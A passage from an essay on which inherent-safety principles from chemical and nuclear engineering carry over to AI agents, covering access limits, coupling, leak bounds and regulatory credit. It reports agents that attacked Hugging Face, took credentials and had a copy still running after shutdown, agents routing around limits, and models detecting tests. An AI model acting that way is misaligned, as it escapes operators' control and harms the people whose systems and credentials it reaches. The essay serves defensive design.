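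The July incident supports this only in part. OpenAI began stopping the tests soon after the alert of 19 July, and nothing like a meltdown followed. But by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days, and 68 days had passed since the first note. The whole family of models was not reported shut down until 23 July, and staff found another copy running on 29 July. Stopping the agents also did not cancel the credentials they had taken, which other people had to replace.

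Loose coupling therefore depends on arrangements that a company can check in advance. Someone must be able to find and stop every copy of an agent, and the work must be able to continue without it. Continuing the work is harder when many products depend on one model, because its customers may all need a replacement on the same day. The company could test whether it can manage by switching off the accounts assistant for a day each quarter and having the clerk pay the invoices herself.

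## Which engineering principles carry over to AI

Perrow wanted plant designers to loosen coupling, and a company has done the same if it can switch off its AI accounts assistant for a day and still pay its bills. Most of the other principles also have some counterpart in AI. In the table, "in part" means that a principle works only for some tasks, or for the things around a model but not for the model itself.

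| Principle | Closest AI counterpart | What would verify it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | No credential, tool or file for the harmful act; no dangerous text in training | A technician fails to do the act with the system's own account; attackers fail to retrain the skill | Carries over for access, in part for skills |
| Substitute | A narrow model instead of a general one | A complete list of its possible outputs | In part |
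| Minimise | Less money, data and time within reach, and fewer copies | The total that all copies can reach together | Carries over |
| Moderate | Work on a copy of the data, not the original | Someone deletes the whole copy and the original survives | In part |
| Simplify | Fewer agents and tools, and a small core of verified code | A proof for the core and a list of links for the rest | In part |
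| Loosen coupling | Delays, one-way data flow, a manual fallback | Planted markers, and a day without the system | Carries over |
| Self-limiting response | A model that declines when it is unsure | Its confidence on inputs unlike its training data | No counterpart yet |
| Full-scale test | A run with the real tools and the full number of copies | The system behaves the same in tests and in use | In part |

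### Why the verdicts differ

Minimising works well because a company can count what it has put within an AI assistant's reach. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) treats reducing a hazard as inherent risk management only if the consequences become tolerable, so how far a company has to go depends on the harm. A company that can survive losing the $60,000 in its payment account has met that standard for money, but cutting the assistant's access from 400,000 files to 40,000 doesn't meet it for privacy if the payroll is still among them.

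Moderation is harder to carry over to AI. Ammonia in water stays dilute without anyone's attention, but most AI measures that resemble dilution need a person or a program to act. For example, a rule that the clerk must send the assistant's drafts herself is a procedural safeguard. Giving the assistant a fresh copy of the customer database each morning, with no access to the live one, is closer to dilution. The assistant can then garble every record in the copy without harming anyone, provided that nothing copies its changes back. This doesn't reduce the harm from theft, because the copy contains the same customer data as the original.

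A system can look simpler on a diagram than it is. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that treating a large model as one component seems to reduce interactions, but the model itself combines a vast number of components, inputs and human choices. A company that replaces six small programs with one general model gets a simpler diagram but can no longer test the six jobs separately. Engineers can prove things about the code around a model, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, current methods cannot give strong assurances of that kind about how a frontier model itself will behave.

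The largest gap is in self-limiting responses. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is the reject option, in which a model that lacks confidence gives no answer and passes the case to a person. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, explains why this can fail. Models are usually least confident near the boundary between two categories, where they have seen many examples of both. In regions with no examples, distance from the boundary means very little, so a hospital's model may be 98 per cent sure about a letter unlike any it has seen. If the hospital checked the model's confidence only on ordinary letters, it would repeat the mistake of the RBMK's engineers, who measured the void coefficient only above half power.

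Varshney's remedy is to send every rare combination of features to a person, but something then has to recognise that the combination is rare, which makes the protection active. A prepaid budget eventually stops an agent, but it stops good runs as readily as bad ones. In most reactors, by contrast, a fault that makes the water boil also weakens the reaction. Agents may even tend to make faults worse, because each one reads its own earlier output and can build on its own mistakes.

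### Where a model is unlike a tank

A hazardous property is often part of what customers pay for, as with petrol's flammability or a model's skill at finding software flaws. But society still limits how much petrol a household can keep. Most users likewise need only a small part of what a general model can do, and *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) concludes that in many safety-critical settings the logical choice is a less complex model or no AI at all. This is good advice for a hospital or a waterworks, but it does little for a developer whose business depends on the general model.

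**Software is very easy to copy.** A stock of four tonnes of cyclohexane doesn't multiply, but one agent can be copied a thousand times within hours. If each copy of the accounts assistant has its own limit of $20,000 a day, ten copies can spend $200,000 a day. The company should therefore put the limit on the bank account, which all the copies share. Copying also helps attackers, because once one person has paid to restore a skill that was filtered out of a model, they can publish the result for everyone.

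This is partly offset by the fact that a model's copies also lack whatever the model lacks. Each tank has to be emptied separately, but a developer filters the training text only once. This matters most for models with published weights, because nobody can limit the number of copies. The Singapore Consensus calls careful filtering of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from such models after release.

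**No conservation law limits what a model can do.** A tank cannot release more ammonia than it holds, and fuel mass limits what a reactor can release. But a model doesn't use up its skills, and an agent can acquire money, credentials or computers it did not start with. The best response is to find something in the deployment that does have a limit, such as the money in an account without an overdraft or the amount of information that can leave a system.

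Suppose the hospital's sorting model can output only one of twenty department names for each letter. Each answer then carries at most

log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits

At 1,000 letters a day, a hijacked model could leak at most about 540 bytes daily, even if somebody outside could read every answer. A 5-megabyte payroll file would take about 25 years to leak. This limit holds however clever the model is, because it depends only on the number of possible answers. But it doesn't protect small secrets, since a ten-character password is only 80 bits and could leak in 19 letters, and it doesn't prevent the harm of sending an urgent letter to the wrong department.

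**An AI system may act to get round a limit**, whereas corrosion doesn't look for the weakest weld. *AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) describes how agents with incomplete instructions or boundaries can find routes and use tools that nobody anticipated or authorised. The July attack on Hugging Face was a case of this. Failure rates are therefore less informative than they are in a chemical plant, because an agent can keep trying and learn from each refusal.

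Removing a route is better than guarding it, because repeated attempts achieve nothing against an account that does not exist. Where a route has to stay open, Gutfraind and Bier recommend borrowing methods from fields that deal with thinking opponents, including randomised checks. If the company confirms a random tenth of its payments by telephone, an agent cannot know which ones to avoid, and there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten fraudulent payments will be checked. Neither removing routes nor checking at random helps if the agent can reach a credential that the company overlooked.

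**A model may recognise a test.** The Singapore Consensus reports that models can now often detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. The sodium in EBR-II behaved the same way whether or not engineers were testing the reactor. Some engineered products have behaved differently under test, such as Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected the laboratory emissions test and cut emissions only during it. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road.

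The equivalent for AI is monitoring in real use, but nobody wants to discover catastrophic behaviour that way. In those cases, it makes sense to test the limits placed on the model rather than the model itself. If an account has no overdraft, a payment larger than the balance fails whether or not the model treats the situation as a test. For dangerous knowledge, evaluators can train the model to be as harmful as an attacker would want and measure the result. According to the Singapore Consensus, such tests are still uncommon for models with published weights, though their developers have the most reason to do them.

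### What "inherently safe" means for a learned model

Möller and Hansson sorted their 24 engineering principles into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney applied all four to machine learning. His example of inherently safe design in ordinary engineering is an airship without hydrogen, which needs no equipment to keep the gas from igniting.

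His version for machine learning is quite different, and recommends models that people can read and inputs that cause the outcome. Suppose a model predicts which pneumonia patients can safely go home, and it learns that those with asthma rarely die. Their death rate is low because hospitals send them straight to intensive care. Someone who can read the model will notice the absurd rule and delete it, but in a large neural network it might stay hidden until patients died.

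A readable model is valuable, but it isn't inherently safe in Kletz's sense. It is easier to analyse, but the hazard remains because its errors can still lead a hospital to send a sick patient home. Varshney's usage is consistent because he defines safety as reducing both risk and uncertainty, for outcomes bad enough to count as harm. Readers who meet the phrase "inherently safe" in this literature should check whether an author claims to have reduced risk or uncertainty.

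Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) argue in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that explaining a complicated model after it has made a prediction does not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model used. The same objection applies to the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. According to the Singapore Consensus, models have justified an answer with a logical argument when they had relied on a hint they should have ignored.

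Few people have claimed success since. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses Varshney's categories, says the field is "far from reaching" inherently safe AI, and focuses instead on detecting errors and improving robustness. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) finds that conventional safety standards do not apply directly to the design of learning algorithms. It notes that industrial standards suggest restricting where critical machine-learning functions may operate. This advice to limit deployment when nobody can bound the model's behaviour predates today's agents by several years.

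### Whether the hazard is in the model

Writers from system safety, the discipline Leveson helped to found, think much of this discussion wrongly starts with the model alone. Dobbe argues that nobody can call a model safe in isolation, because safety depends on the software, people, rules and organisations around it. Making the model more reliable is not enough, since an accurate face-recognition system used maliciously reliably harms the people it identifies. Perfect reliability is not necessary either. Airlines use weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, and flights stay safe because pilots get updated measurements and training for sudden changes.

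Dobbe also applies Leveson's "curse of flexibility" to AI. Software has no physical limit like the strength of steel in a bridge, so companies keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands the whole system. He considers generative AI the extreme case and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

That conclusion goes a little too far. The safety of a deployment does depend on its surroundings, but a model can also be hazardous in itself. A drum of phosgene is dangerous in any warehouse, and a published model that can guide someone through making a weapon can do so on any computer. Dobbe's argument is a good reason not to call a model safe based on its test scores, but a weaker reason to stop looking for hazards in the model.

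Kroll and colleagues find that organisations building AI show the same conditions that preceded earlier disasters, including rushed work and managers who do not want bad news. They say that current AI research gives too little attention to designs that leave no hazard to control. They overstate the Chernobyl evidence when they write that investigators found no departure from procedure, because INSAG-7 found that the operators had let the reactivity margin fall below its legal minimum. Their broader point, that a system can fail even when every component meets its specification, does not depend on that case.

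Kroll and colleagues' most useful example comes from the software industry. Engineers who keep large websites running use an "error budget", an amount of failure that managers agree to tolerate in advance. A service that may be down 0.1 per cent of the time has about 43 minutes a month, and once it has used them up, new features have to wait. Failures therefore slow down the changes that tend to cause them, which is the nearest thing in this field to a reactor whose power falls as it heats. The error budget is still a procedural safeguard, since Kroll and colleagues note that the leadership can often override it, although doing so is deliberately made difficult.

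Kroll and colleagues attribute the opposing view, that AI is too new for old safety concepts to apply, to Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors. This description fits Hendrycks poorly, at least now, because *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) presents aircraft and nuclear plants as sources of principles for AI.

Some people who generally favour borrowing from engineering have more specific doubts. Feakins and colleagues want developers to adopt safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, but expect many quantitative methods to work poorly because AI systems are so uncertain. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that engineers designed safety cases for mature technologies, and warn that a safety case can create a false sense of safety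 when the risks are numerous and poorly defined.

These objections are strong against putting a probability on every branch of an event tree, but much weaker against a claim such as "this agent can spend at most $60,000", which needs no probabilities and no theory of how the model works. Some system-safety methods also avoid probabilities. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses one to trace how a command could become unsafe in a particular control structure, and offers it to practitioners who have to find such paths in their own systems.

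### Credit for removing a hazard

Product-safety engineers agree that inherently safe design comes first, then guards and protective devices, then warnings and instructions. Ziosi and colleagues describe how the international guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 sets out this order, and Hendershot gives much the same ranking for chemical plants.

For AI, the answer is mixed:

- **The European Union's AI Act** has a similar order for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 9 will require providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to control the risks that remain, then to inform and, where appropriate, train the organisations that use the system. But putting design first does not excuse a provider from the Act's other duties.
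- **The same Act's rules for general-purpose models** come closer to giving credit. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and a provider may argue that its model is an exception because of its specific characteristics. In principle, a developer could point to filtered training data. Like the fuel-mass limit in Part 57, the threshold is easy to check and a poor measure of the hazard, since a filtered model and an unfiltered one can use the same amount of computing.
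- **Developers' own frameworks** reward the absence of a hazard indirectly. Feakins and colleagues describe them as naming capabilities that a developer must safeguard against, so a model without the capability needs fewer safeguards. It makes no difference whether the developer removed the capability or the model never had it.

None of these gives explicit credit for removing a hazard instead of guarding against it, whereas a nuclear regulator lets a plant with proven passive cooling do without safety-grade pumps. Without such credit, a developer may pay for filtering and still have to meet every other requirement in full.

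However, it is too early to give filtering full credit. Hansson draws the lesson from the *Titanic* that a better early barrier does not justify weakening the later ones. The ship's watertight compartments were at least hard to remove, whereas attackers can reverse some AI safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues worry that such safeguards will give decision-makers unjustified confidence.

Credit for removing an AI agent's access could start now, because anyone can check that the access is gone. An agent with no outward channel does not need a program to scan its outgoing messages, provided a technician has tested every way out and repeats the tests after each update.

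For dangerous skills, a more modest rule would help. In their worked example, Feakins and colleagues accept that some weapons-related text will remain in the training data and go straight on to training the model to refuse. This skips the step of removing most of the text, which may still be worth doing. A regulator could ask developers to record which hazards they considered removing, how far they got and why they stopped, as EPA's 2026 proposal would for new chemical processes. The records would show how often developers choose a safeguard because removal is impossible, and how often because removal would reduce their sales.
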